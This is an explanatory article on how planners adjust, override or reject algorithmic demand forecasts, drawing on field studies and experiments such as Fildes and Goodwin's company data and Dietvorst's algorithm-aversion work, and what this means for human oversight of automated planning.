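# When people adjust or ignore algorithmic forecasts, and how that affects oversight of automated planning

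## How a machine forecast becomes a plan, and where people step in

Many firms and public bodies use algorithms to forecast demand, set prices, place orders and score cases, and they often let a person change the result. Psychologists and researchers in forecasting and operations management study when people make changes, how large the changes are, and whether they improve the decision. Their findings bear on human oversight, in which a person can notice a machine's errors and change or stop what it does. Oversight works only if the person intervenes in the right cases and leaves the machine alone in the others.

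### Statistical rules and the broken leg

Before planning software existed, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend if released, with those of simple statistical rules in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The rules usually did as well or better. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest case Meehl found, a 1928 report by the sociologist Ernest Burgess on 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board. Burgess scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as his age and whether he had held a job, and added up the scores. With a cut-off of ten favourable factors, his predictions were correct for 86 percent of the men he expected to keep parole and 51 percent of those he expected to break it. Two prison psychiatrists were correct for 85 and 80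 percent of the men in the first group they predicted and 30 and 51 percent in the second, and they had the option of answering "uncertain", which the rule lacked.

Later reviews had similar results. By Recht's account, Grove and colleagues collected 136 such comparisons in 2000. The mechanical method was ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two were roughly level in 48 percent, and the expert was clearly ahead in fewer than 6 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 48 comparisons in 2006 and found the statistical method ahead in 52 percent, the two level in 38 percent, and the expert ahead in 10 percent.

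Meehl also gave the standard reply, using the example of a Professor Glotz who, according to a table of his past behaviour, goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. If he has a broken leg this Friday, anyone who knows about it will put his chances near zero, but the table doesn't include broken legs. Meehl accepted that experts can spot such cases, but insisted on counting how often their exceptions turn out to be right. Predicting "not this Friday" increases the number of correct predictions only if Glotz stays at home on more than half of the Fridays that the expert picks out. A broken leg easily meets that standard, though a feeling that he looked tired on Thursday probably doesn't.

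Recht argues that judging predictions by their average performance almost guarantees that a statistical rule will do at least as well as an expert who sees the same data. For any group of cases that look identical in the data, the best possible prediction depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and a statistical rule estimates that frequency. The expert can do better only by distinguishing among those cases using private information, which is anything with predictive value that the person knows and the algorithm does not use.

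Meehl confined his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, so it does not automatically apply to a sales forecast, where the answer is a number. Rules also become less accurate as the population they describe changes. But supermarket ordering meets most of the conditions that favour a rule. Orders recur every few days, most of the relevant records are already in a database, and the firm cares about its average result.

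### From sales data to delivery

Take an order for tinned tomatoes in one store. The software starts from the store's sales history, usually with other data alongside. Chain Store Age's *Supermarket chain taps AI to improve automated replenishment* (2017) described one such system at Morrisons, a British grocer, which adopted it to automate the ordering of 26,000 long-life products in all 491 of its stores. That software combines the chain's own data with weather forecasts and public holidays. (If every store stocked every product, that would make nearly 13 million pairs of product and store, far more than anyone could check one by one.)

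A forecasting model uses these data to predict demand, say 100 tins over the days that the next delivery has to cover. An optimiser, a program that searches for the cheapest order that will keep the shelf stocked, combines the forecast with the stock record, the case size and a safety margin. In a simplified version, it adds a margin of 20 tins, subtracts the 40 already on the shelf, and rounds the resulting 80 up to seven cases of 12. This proposed order then goes to a person for approval. SAP's *Processing Order Proposal Items in the Store* describes a typical screen, which shows a store manager the assortments in the store, by shelf or merchandise category, next to their order lines. Once the manager approves the order, the store receives 84 tins.

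A person can act on this order at three points:

- They can change the forecast that goes in. A planner who expects a street fair raises 100 to 130, and the optimiser turns that into ten cases. Any staffing or transport plan that draws on the same forecast changes too.
- They can change the order that comes out. The manager leaves the forecast at 100 and types ten cases over seven. The same tins arrive, but the forecast still shows 100 to everyone else who uses it, and any surplus on the shelf will shrink the next proposed order.
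- They can accept or reject the whole proposal as it stands, and if they reject it, order by hand.

Which of these a firm should allow depends partly on profit. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment on one version of this question at a chain of spare-parts shops.

An override is any replacement of a machine's forecast, order, price or decision with a person's own. A judgmental adjustment is narrower, covering only a person's change, up or down, to a system's forecast. The two can look identical on screen, but the reasoning behind them can differ a lot. Suppose the software forecasts tomato sales of 100 and two planners each enter 130. One starts from 100 and adds 30 because of a fair. The other ignores the 100 and makes a separate estimate. The second planner has neglected the forecast, meaning they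 decided as if it didn't exist, so their estimate doesn't use any pattern the model found in years of sales.

The forecasting literature recommends the first planner's method. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin) advises people to adjust a statistical forecast only when they have important information about coming events, such as a sales promotion, that the model lacks. They should adjust for that information alone and write down the reason. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) applies the same idea by asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for what they know and the algorithm does not use, instead of asking them for a forecast.

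A firm can also buy a forecasting system, like it and use it daily while accepting few of its forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin followed a pharmaceutical company over fifteen years. At the start, its managers believed they were using their forecasting software extensively, but they made most of the forecasts by using its override facility to replace the software's numbers with their own.

### Two jobs for one reviewer

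The person at the approval screen usually has to add information that the system lacks and catch the system's errors, and firms seldom separate these two jobs. Colemans, an 11-store grocer, seems to have had both in mind. Its spokesman Bennett told Supermarket News that there is "too much risk not to review orders" and that store managers will always have to override or adjust some of them, whatever parameters go into the system.

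The table below uses the tomato order to show how different the jobs are. In the middle column, a planner adds information about the fair, while in the last column, somebody has typed an extra zero into the stock record. In every case, the shelf actually holds 40 tins and customers turn out to want 110.

| | Software alone | Planner raises the forecast | Extra zero in the stock record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
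| Forecast sales | 100 | 130 | 100 |
| Safety margin | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stock on record | 40 | 40 | 400 |
| Tins needed | 80 | 110 | none |
| Proposed order | 7 cases (84 tins) | 10 cases (120 tins) | none |
| Result | 14 tins left | 50 tins left | 70 tins short |

The information that people add is not always about demand. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined 19,417 combinations of item and store in five shops of one supermarket chain, and found that managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. The managers were apparently considering the cost of handling goods inside the store, which the automated system ignored. They also seemed to allow for the extra sales that a better-stocked shelf can bring. The researchers then wrote a rule that learned from the managers' changes, and it spread the handling work more evenly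 than the managers had, with similar average days of inventory. Once somebody has built a manager's private information into the system, the manager no longer has to supply it.

There is less evidence about how often people catch errors. RELEX Solutions, a vendor of replenishment software, warns that wrong basic data, such as a product's size or its supplier, can pass unnoticed through an automated process, whereas people who handle orders by hand sometimes notice the mistake. This is plausible, but RELEX gives no figures for how often they do.

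Being good at adding information is poor evidence of being good at catching errors, and vice versa, because the two jobs require different knowledge. To add information, the planner has to know about local conditions. To catch the extra zero, somebody has to know what a normal proposal looks like and how the data go wrong, and has to keep checking through long runs of correct proposals. A manager who knows the area well may never open the stock record, and a clerk who checks every record against the shelf may not know that a fair is coming. People who study forecasts can also easily miss the error in the last column, because the forecast there is as good as in the first column and the warning sign is a missing order.

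### Measuring what the person did

Forecast value added compares the forecast before and after a person touched it. It is the error of the system's forecast minus the error of the adjusted forecast, with both errors taken as positive numbers. The system's forecast is 100, the planner changes it to 130, and sales are 110:

|100 − 110| − |130 − 110| = 10 − 20 = −10

The negative sign means that the adjustment made the forecast less accurate. The planner was right to raise the forecast, since sales came in above 100, but raised it too much. Any figure between 100 and 120 would have been more accurate than the system's forecast, while 130 would have been more accurate only if sales had passed 115, halfway between 100 and 130.

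One item in one week shows very little, so firms average over many items and weeks. In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) describes storing the statistical forecast, the final forecast and the actual sales for each item and each week. A hundred items over a year give 5,200 records. He also adds a naive forecast, which repeats the last period's sales, as a baseline. In his worked example, the average percentage error is 50 percent for the naive forecast, 40 percent for the statistical one and 42 percent after management has made its changes. A firm that looked only at the overall 8-point improvement on the naive forecast would miss that management's changes added 2 points of error and took up managers' time. Gilliland warns that such small differences can be chance, and that an average over a group of products can hide items on which a step did much better or much worse.

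Average value added can also hide whether a person improved sound forecasts or caught bad ones. Suppose two planners each review 100 forecasts, of which 99 are sound and one is 900 units too high because of a data error. The first planner improves each sound forecast by one unit and misses the error. Her average value added is 0.99 units, but she failed as a check on the machine. The second planner corrects the error and makes each sound forecast five units worse. His average is higher, at (900 − 495) / 100 = 4.05 units, even though he made 99 of the 100 forecasts worse. A manager who spots the extra zero in the tomato stock record and orders seven cases adds no measured value, because the forecast didn't change.

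Weight on advice measures something else, namely how far a person moves towards the machine. It comes from research on advice between people. In the usual set-up, which *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* traces to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), a participant estimates some unknown quantity, then sees an adviser's estimate, then gives a final answer. The weight is

(final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

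A weight of 0 means the person kept their own estimate and neglected the advice entirely, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice outright. Suppose the tomato planner expected sales of 150, then saw the system's forecast of 100 and settled on 130. The weight is (130 − 150) / (100 − 150) = −20 / −50 = 0.4, which is within the ordinary range for advice in general. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, found that people moved an average of 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality.

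The same decision can look good on one measure and bad on the other. With sales of 110, the planner's first estimate was off by 40 and the final answer by only 20, so moving toward the machine's forecast halved the planner's error. But the final answer was still 10 units further from actual sales than the machine's forecast. A weight of 0.8 would have given exactly 110, but nobody could have known that before the sales came in, and the weight alone doesn't show who was right.

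The measures also need different records. Forecast value added needs the outcome, which a firm eventually has. Weight on advice needs the person's estimate from before they saw the machine's number, but planners normally see the system's forecast as soon as they open the screen. Company data therefore suit forecast value added better, and most of what researchers know about weight on advice comes from experiments.

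## When demand planners change a forecast, and whether it gets better

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and their outcomes from four British-based companies to find out whether planners' changes help. Three were manufacturers (of medicines, food and household cleaning products) that forecast a month ahead, and the fourth was a retailer that forecast a week ahead. At each company, software produced forecasts from past sales, and forecasting, marketing, production and sales staff met to review them and agree on the final figures. On average, their changes made the forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers and less accurate at the retailer.

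### How often planners step in, and what prompts them

Planners at the food manufacturer changed 92 percent of the software's forecasts, according to *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same data. The figure was 63 percent at the pharmaceutical company, 61 percent at the maker of cleaning products, and 14 and 8 percent in two product groups at the retailer. Workload explains part of the difference. The retailer's four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to get through each week, while the pharmaceutical company spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 review meetings (Fildes and Goodwin, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, 2007).

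Franses and Legerstee note in *What drives the quality of expert SKU-level sales forecasts* that managers in dozens of countries at another pharmaceutical firm made forecasts that differed from the software's in about 90 percent of cases. (An SKU, or stock-keeping unit, is a single product in a single size and variety.) Few firms can have private information about nine in ten of their products every month, so something else must prompt many of these changes.

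Forecasters name promotions as their most important reason for adjusting a forecast, according to *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* (Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal). This is sensible, because simple forecasting software usually has no information about upcoming promotions. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024) also lists optimism and a large error in the previous forecast as triggers. In the four companies, the software could highlight such errors on a summary screen, and planners studied the latest movements in sales closely while often ignoring older data. They also found it easy to explain whatever they saw. For example, they said sales rose before a price increase because customers were stocking up, and that sales hadn't risen before the previous year's increase because customers were nervous about interest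 rates. Some of these explanations may have been true, but people can explain random swings just as easily.

Managers also seem to adjust forecasts out of habit. Franses and Legerstee (2009), in *Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts*, could largely predict a manager's next adjustment, and the manager's own previous adjustment counted about three times as much in that prediction as the software's past errors. If managers were only responding to news about one-off events, their adjustments shouldn't be predictable in this way.

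Planners also face pressure from colleagues. Marketing and sales staff are enthusiastic about their own campaigns, and Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin note in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?* that planners sometimes change a forecast to match a budget or target set by senior managers. Many other changes are tiny and have no obvious purpose. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners make some of them to show that they are doing their job. A consultant told them that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then tire and approve the rest.

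In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69 percent said their company recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. Researchers therefore usually know how much a planner changed a forecast but have to infer why.

### What the changes did to accuracy

The 2006 working paper splits the results by whether planners raised or lowered the forecast. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, after the researchers trimmed the most extreme values. The baseline is the naive forecast, which assumes that sales will be the same as last period's.

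| Forecasts | Number | Naive forecast | Software's forecast | Final forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 39.8 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 41.4 | 46.9 | 26.6 |
| Manufacturers, unchanged | 3,174 | 37.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 64.9 |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 24.5 | 40.9 | 28.5 |
| Retailer, unchanged | 50,427 | 17.5 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

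The manufacturers' planners cut the average error by 20 points when they lowered a forecast, but added more than 10 points when they raised one. The median error on raised forecasts fell slightly, from 20.2 to 17.6 percent, which suggests that a minority of very large misses pushed up the average. Across all the forecasts they changed, the planners reduced the average error by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones. That figure seems to describe only the lowered forecasts. Spread over all the forecasts the planners changed, the gain comes to about 9 points, still more than double what they achieved.

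The manufacturers' planners changed most of their forecasts. The ones they left unchanged had a median error of only 13.6 percent, so the planners were right to leave most of those alone. But the average error was 60.5 percent, which means that some of the unchanged forecasts were very wrong. Repeating the last month's sales would have reduced the average to 37.5 percent. Fildes and colleagues suggest that in a limited number of cases the planners failed to act on a strong signal in the latest sales figure.

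The retailer's planners doubled the error when they raised forecasts, but they were partly estimating how much stock to hold, not how much would sell. If the software forecast sales of 500, they might enter 550 because 550 units in stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. Compared with actual sales, such a number will be too high even if it is a good stock level. Still, the retailer had never defined what the figure meant, so other managers could easily take 550 as expected sales, and nobody had worked out how high a risk of running out was acceptable.

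### Why downward changes do better

A planner's change improves the software's forecast only if actual sales end up closer to the planner's number than to the software's. A change in the right direction therefore helps, even if it overshoots, as long as it is less than twice the change needed. A change in the wrong direction always makes the forecast worse.

At the manufacturers, 34 percent of upward changes were in the wrong direction and another 32 percent went past actual sales. For downward changes, the figures were 28 and 25 percent, and nearly half did not go far enough. Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference between upward and downward changes to optimism about promotions and price cuts, encouraged by colleagues in sales. After a wrong-direction change at the manufacturers, 33 percent of the following changes were also in the wrong direction, or 43 percent when the following change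 was upward. This suggests that planners were not just getting the timing wrong, a possibility Fildes and Goodwin considered. If planners had expected a rise in sales one month and it came the next, the next month's adjustment should usually have been in the right direction.

Optimism probably isn't the whole explanation, because the arithmetic also favours downward changes:

- Planners can't lower a forecast by more than 100 percent, but they can raise it by any amount. The manufacturers' average upward change was 57.5 percent of the software's forecast, and the average downward change was 21.7 percent.
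- A percentage error has no upper limit when the forecast is too high, but it can't exceed 100 percent when the forecast is too low. If sales are 20, a forecast of 100 has an error of 400 percent, while a forecast of zero has an error of 100 percent. A few bad upward changes can therefore dominate an average.
- The forecasts that planners lowered were worse to begin with (an average error of 46.9 percent against 29.1), which left more room for improvement.

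Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, warn that many common error measures don't suit judging adjustments, so the size of the gap between upward and downward changes in the table is somewhat uncertain. But the share of changes in the wrong direction, which doesn't depend on percentage errors, was also higher for upward changes.

### Does a large change mean real information?

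Large changes went in the right direction more often than small ones. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size, measured relative to the software's forecast. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 55 percent of the smaller half and 74 percent of the larger half were in the right direction. For downward changes, the figures were 63 and 79 percent. The retailer's planners did worse than chance on their smaller upward changes, getting the direction right only 36 percent of the time.

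The obvious explanation is that planners make a large change only when they have reliable news, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, whereas they make small changes to hedge or tweak the forecast. Whether a very small change helps depends almost entirely on its direction, which a planner with no useful information will get right about half the time. Small changes therefore tend to make forecasts neither much better nor much worse, and their main drawback is the time people spend on them.

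But the researchers didn't observe what information the planners had. They assumed that a large change meant reliable information, and then found that large changes did better. That fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, in which planners make large changes when the software's forecast is plainly out of line with recent sales. Anyone can see that from the sales graph without knowing anything about next month.

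The results for the retailer support the simpler explanation. When its planners lowered a forecast, the average error fell from 40.9 to 28.5 percent, but a naive forecast that repeated last week's sales would have done better, with an error of 24.5 percent on the same items. The working paper also reports that adjustments in the same direction as the latest movement in sales tended to improve accuracy most. The manufacturers' downward changes are better evidence that planners had private information, since their average error was 26.6 percent, compared with 41.4 percent for the naive forecast.

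*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) tested these ideas on a larger scale by applying one method of analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes, particularly large ones, typically improved it. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value.

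This is a serious problem for the idea that an adjustment's size indicates good information, but weak evidence across six datasets is still compatible with some planners in some firms using private information well. The datasets also differed a lot. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) cites an earlier version of the study for a range of 16.5 to 84.4 percent, apparently the share of products whose forecasts improved in each dataset. A firm can't tell from the overall average where its planners fall in that range.

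Planners can also have useful information and overstate it, as the tomato planner did with the fair. *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?* (Franses and Legerstee, 2010) examined the multinational pharmaceutical firm whose managers changed about 90 percent of forecasts. The managers' forecasts were at best as good as the software's and more often worse, which the researchers attributed to managers giving their own contribution too much weight.

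### When the forecast comes from machine learning

Most of these records involve fairly simple software. A common method is exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent sales more weight. Machine-learning systems can also use prices, weather and holidays, including some of the information a planner would otherwise add.

Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied how planners at a large European retailer responded to an AI system's forecasts. They applied machine learning to 30 million forecasts from 2019, each for one product in one store on one day, to find which circumstances were associated with adjustments and which with good adjustments. Price, freshness and discounts were important factors in when planners intervened. Large upward changes were more frequent than large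 downward ones and often inaccurate. Large downward changes were generally more accurate but too rare to make up the difference, and the planners did not improve accuracy on average.

Downward changes still seem to have an advantage when the software is better, but the advantage of large changes depends on their direction. Large upward changes at this retailer did not do well, which suggests that a large change is not a reliable sign of good information.

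People may contribute more when they help to produce the forecast than when they correct it afterwards. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, compared three levels of human involvement for about 1,888 products that a multinational consumer-goods company supplied to a large Chinese online retailer. In the first, people designed and trained the system but did not intervene afterwards. In the second, they intervened in the main steps of each prediction, and in the third, in every step. The researchers matched products on turnover, price, segment and category. Full human involvement worked best for long-range forecasts under low uncertainty. People were least likely to improve short-range forecasts under high uncertainty.

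The result for uncertainty is plausible because random swings in sales give people more false patterns to find and make it harder to see what a real event did. Fildes and colleagues also found, in the four companies, that adjustments worked better for products with steadier sales. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) gives some support to the result for time horizon, reporting that managers' changes reduced accuracy at every horizon but did so least for distant periods. This is weaker evidence than a gain in accuracy would be, and it comes from managers who corrected a finished forecast. Revilla and colleagues call their study a field experiment, but they compared matched products, so the products under each arrangement may still have differed in ways that the four matching criteria missed.

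### After an adjustment goes badly wrong

A planner who has just made a forecast much worse has an obvious reason to be more careful the next month. Petropoulos and colleagues tested whether planners actually are, using 774 products from the multinational pharmaceutical firm. They compared the change that the planner made with the change that would have been perfect:

β = (planner's forecast − software's forecast) / (actual sales − software's forecast)

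A β of 1 is a perfect adjustment, any value between 0 and 2 improves the forecast, and a negative value means the planner adjusted in the wrong direction. For the tomato planner, β is (130 − 100) / (110 − 100) = 3. The researchers define a "big loss" as a β below −1 or above 3, which means the adjustment more than doubled the software's error. The tomato planner exactly doubled the error, from 10 tins to 20, so this adjustment falls just short of a big loss.

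Of more than 18,000 adjustments, 49 percent improved the forecast and 25.4 percent were big losses. After a big loss, about 30 percent of planners' next changes were very large (in the top quarter by size), compared with 23 percent at other times. Another big loss was also more likely, at 33 percent compared with 23 percent. Planners tended to repeat the same mistake, so one who had forecast much too high was more likely to raise the next forecast than to lower it. Adjusted forecasts were on average 14.2 percent less accurate than the software's after a big loss, and 1.7 percent more accurate after any other result.

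Petropoulos and colleagues checked several explanations. If planners had been inflating forecasts because running out of a drug is worse than having too much, they should have raised them consistently, but 42 percent of the changes were downward. If planners had been expecting a delayed event, the software's forecasts should have been far off when it happened, but after two big losses in a row the software's errors were smaller than usual. The researchers conclude that planners kept acting on information that was unreliable or that they had misread, even after sales had differed from what they expected. They inferred this by ruling out other explanations, without seeing the information the planners had used.

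Some of the pattern could also come from differences between products rather than reactions to losses. A planner who makes a large upward change to the same drug every month will have many large changes and many big losses, often in adjacent months. That would fit the strong habits that Franses and Legerstee found at the same firm. A big loss can also be small in units. If the software forecasts 100, the planner enters 104 and sales are 101, β is 4, but the planner may never notice an error of three units.

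The planners did not correct themselves, but their changes probably contained some useful information. When the researchers averaged the planner's forecast with the software's after each big loss, the result was 3.5 percent more accurate than the software's forecast alone.

### How a promotion distracts from the average

Company records rarely show what planners were looking at, so Fildes and colleagues ran two experiments in which they controlled this information. In the first, 112 management students in Britain and Turkey acted as forecasters for a supermarket supplier. The researchers told them that promotions raised sales by 50 percent on average. For each of 12 products, the students saw 24 periods of sales that included one past promotion, a software forecast that left out the coming promotion, and up to four statements about the coming promotion. They might read, for example, that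 the company was spending double the usual amount or that a hoped-for celebrity endorsement had fallen through.

The best approach was to add 50 percent every time, because an average of many past promotions is a better guide than any single one. The statements didn't show how much a bigger budget or a missing celebrity changes sales, and they made no difference in the simulation. Even so, the students' median estimate was an increase of 30 percent. Their median guess before the task had been exactly 50 percent, so the lower estimate didn't come from a belief that promotions were weak.

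Two things moved the students' forecasts away from the average increase. First, they seem to have chosen a figure somewhere between the software's forecast and the sales achieved in the last promotion. If the software forecasts 100 tins and the last promotion sold 160, a planner who chooses the midpoint enters 130, although the average increase would give 150. Second, the students forecast lower as the balance of statements became more unfavourable, and even an equal number of favourable and unfavourable statements moved them further from the average than no statements did.

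In the second experiment, 30 executives on a forecasting course saw either the past promotion or the statements, never both. Each kind of information influenced their estimates, which were closer to the right answer than those in the first experiment, with a mean of 49.4 percent and a median of 39.8. The evidence that people underestimate promotions is therefore weaker here than the evidence that they get distracted. Participants in both experiments may also have felt that the researchers couldn't want them to type 50 percent every time, and planners at a review meeting may well feel something similar.

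Participants in the laboratory mostly forecast too low, while planners in companies tend to forecast too high. Fahimnia and colleagues describe an earlier study of a manufacturer by Trapero and others, in which managers' changes for promotions were frequently too large. The difference may arise because laboratory participants don't face the same pressure for high sales. Fildes and colleagues tried to create a desire for high sales by offering some students a reward if the promotion did better than average. It had no effect, but the reward was only a chance of a shopping voucher, a much weaker incentive than pressure from a sales director.

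Concern about running out of stock could be another part of the answer. Fahimnia and colleagues ran an experiment with 313 people, over 85 percent of them experienced forecasters. They varied the target service level, which is how reliably the company wants to avoid running out. This target should affect how much a firm orders, but it doesn't affect how much customers will want. Yet participants, like the British retailer's planners, confused the two, and were more inclined to forecast too high during promotions when the target was high.

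### What company records leave open

Planners have reasons for changing some forecasts and not others. Comparing the software's forecast with the planner's for the same product shows fairly well how the change affected that forecast, but it doesn't show what would happen if planners changed other forecasts, or if a manager told them to make only large changes. Planners might follow such a rule by simply enlarging their small changes, which would make those changes more harmful.

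Sales records are also an imperfect measure of demand. If a planner lowers a forecast too far, the store orders too little and sells out. Recorded sales can't exceed what was in stock, so the low forecast looks accurate. This could make downward changes look better than they are, and it is hard to judge by how much without records of when shelves were empty.

There is little evidence so far on planners who work with forecasts from language models. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a language model, rather than a planner, revises the baseline forecast, using a restricted set of actions that it has to support with evidence. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, keeps a person in charge. It proposes a trial that would store every version of each forecast, measure how long reviews take, and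 count the times users rightly rejected an unsupported forecast. That count would help fill the gap in research on catching errors, but the trial is still a proposal.

A more accurate forecast is valuable to a firm only if it changes a decision and its consequences, as *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) emphasises. If a planner corrects the tomato forecast from 100 to 103 and sales are 103, the forecast has improved, but the optimiser will still order seven cases.

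## Why people reject or prefer an algorithm's advice

At some firms, planners change nine out of ten of their software's forecasts. Company records can't show whether this is distrust of machines, because they don't show how the same planners would have treated a colleague's forecast. Psychologists have run experiments that make this comparison, but their results seem to conflict. Some found algorithm aversion, which means choosing one's own or another person's judgment over an algorithm known to do better. Others found algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. The same planner can show both, by trusting the software more than a colleague but less than her own judgment.

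### Seeing the model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people bet on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory forecast how well real business students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. They saw the same eight facts about each student that the model used, such as admission test scores and work experience.

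A quarter of the participants first made practice forecasts for 15 students and saw how far off they were. Another quarter saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and how far off those were, another quarter did both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. They had to make the same choice for all ten students.

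Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Across the experiments, people who skipped the practice stage chose the model more often than the human, but people who had seen the model's forecasts mostly bet on the human. In the first experiment, the share who chose the model was roughly 40 percentage points lower among people who had seen both forecasters than among people who hadn't seen the model, an estimate calculated from the test statistics.

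In two of the experiments, participants instead ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers. Their errors were almost twice as large as the model's, and the same calculation gives a gap of at most about 16 points. A large advantage for the model may therefore weaken the reaction, but the difference may also arise because these participants were online workers rather than laboratory volunteers.

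Most people who rejected the model after seeing both forecasters had no reason to think the human had done better. Of the 741 participants who saw both, 610 saw the model make smaller errors. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who hadn't seen it perform, though in one of the airline experiments the difference could have been due to chance. The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own judgment can't fully explain it. Participants did seem more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

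Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence faster in a machine than in a person who makes the same mistake. On a five-point scale, people's average confidence in the model was 3.04 if they had seen neither the model nor themselves forecast, and 2.49 if they had seen only the model do so. Their average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 if they had seen neither, and 2.47 if they had seen only their own, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

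Part of this loss of confidence was justified. In the larger airline experiment, people with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got about 6 right. People who had seen its forecasts expected about 15, which was closer to the truth, yet they made worse bets. People who had seen both forecasters correctly estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks but put the model's at 6.5, when it was really 4.4. On average they still considered the model more accurate, so something other than a belief about average accuracy must have led many of them to bet on themselves.

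Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed one possible explanation in *People reject algorithms in uncertain decision domains because they have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error*. Diminishing sensitivity means that the difference between errors of 0 and 5 matters more to people than the difference between errors of 50 and 55. Such people may prefer a riskier method that might be nearly perfect to a steadier one with a lower average error.

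Suppose a planner's annoyance grows with the square root of the error. A model that is always 10 tins off causes an annoyance of √10, or about 3.2. Her own hunches are 1 tin off half the time and 25 tins off the other half. Their average error is 13 tins, which is larger than the model's, but their average annoyance is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, so she prefers her hunches.

This would matter most where outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best model's forecasts are rarely close there. The explanation fits the 2015 experiments less well. In every group that Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, but many still bet on the human.

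### A little control over the forecast

Participants in those experiments could not change the model's forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model more readily if they could. In the first of four experiments in the working-paper version, 288 people forecast the percentile scores of 20 high-school students on a maths test. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, but hadn't seen its individual errors.

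Some participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own. Others had the same choice but could change the model's forecasts if they chose them, by moving each one a limited amount or by replacing any 10 of the 20. The table shows the percentage who chose the model in this experiment and in two online experiments with 1,040 and 816 people.

| Task | Fixed model | Adjustable model |
| --- | --- | --- |
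| Test scores, laboratory | 32 | 76 (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73 (any 10 forecasts) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47 | 75 (each forecast by up to 5 ranks); 77 (any 10 forecasts) |
| Test scores, online | 47 | 71 (by up to 10 percentiles); 71 (by up to 5); 68 (by up to 2) |

Being able to change the forecasts mattered a great deal, but the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. People also changed forecasts by less than they were allowed to, moving them on average by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

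Participants who could adjust the model usually did better than those who couldn't, mainly because fewer of them forecast without it. In the fourth experiment, 818 people used the model for one round and then chose a method for a second. Those who chose to adjust the model by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as the 18.2 for those who left it unchanged. Those who chose to use the model freely were off by 20.3, and those who chose to work without it by 24.5. Because people picked their own method, the differences may partly reflect who chose each one. Letting people replace whole forecasts was less reliable. In the airline experiment, people who could replace any 10 forecasts did no better overall than people with the fixed model, even though far more of them chose to use the model.

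Letting people adjust the model in the first round also made them more willing to use it unchanged in the second. Thirty percent of them chose to do so, compared with 12 percent of those who had not been allowed to adjust it.

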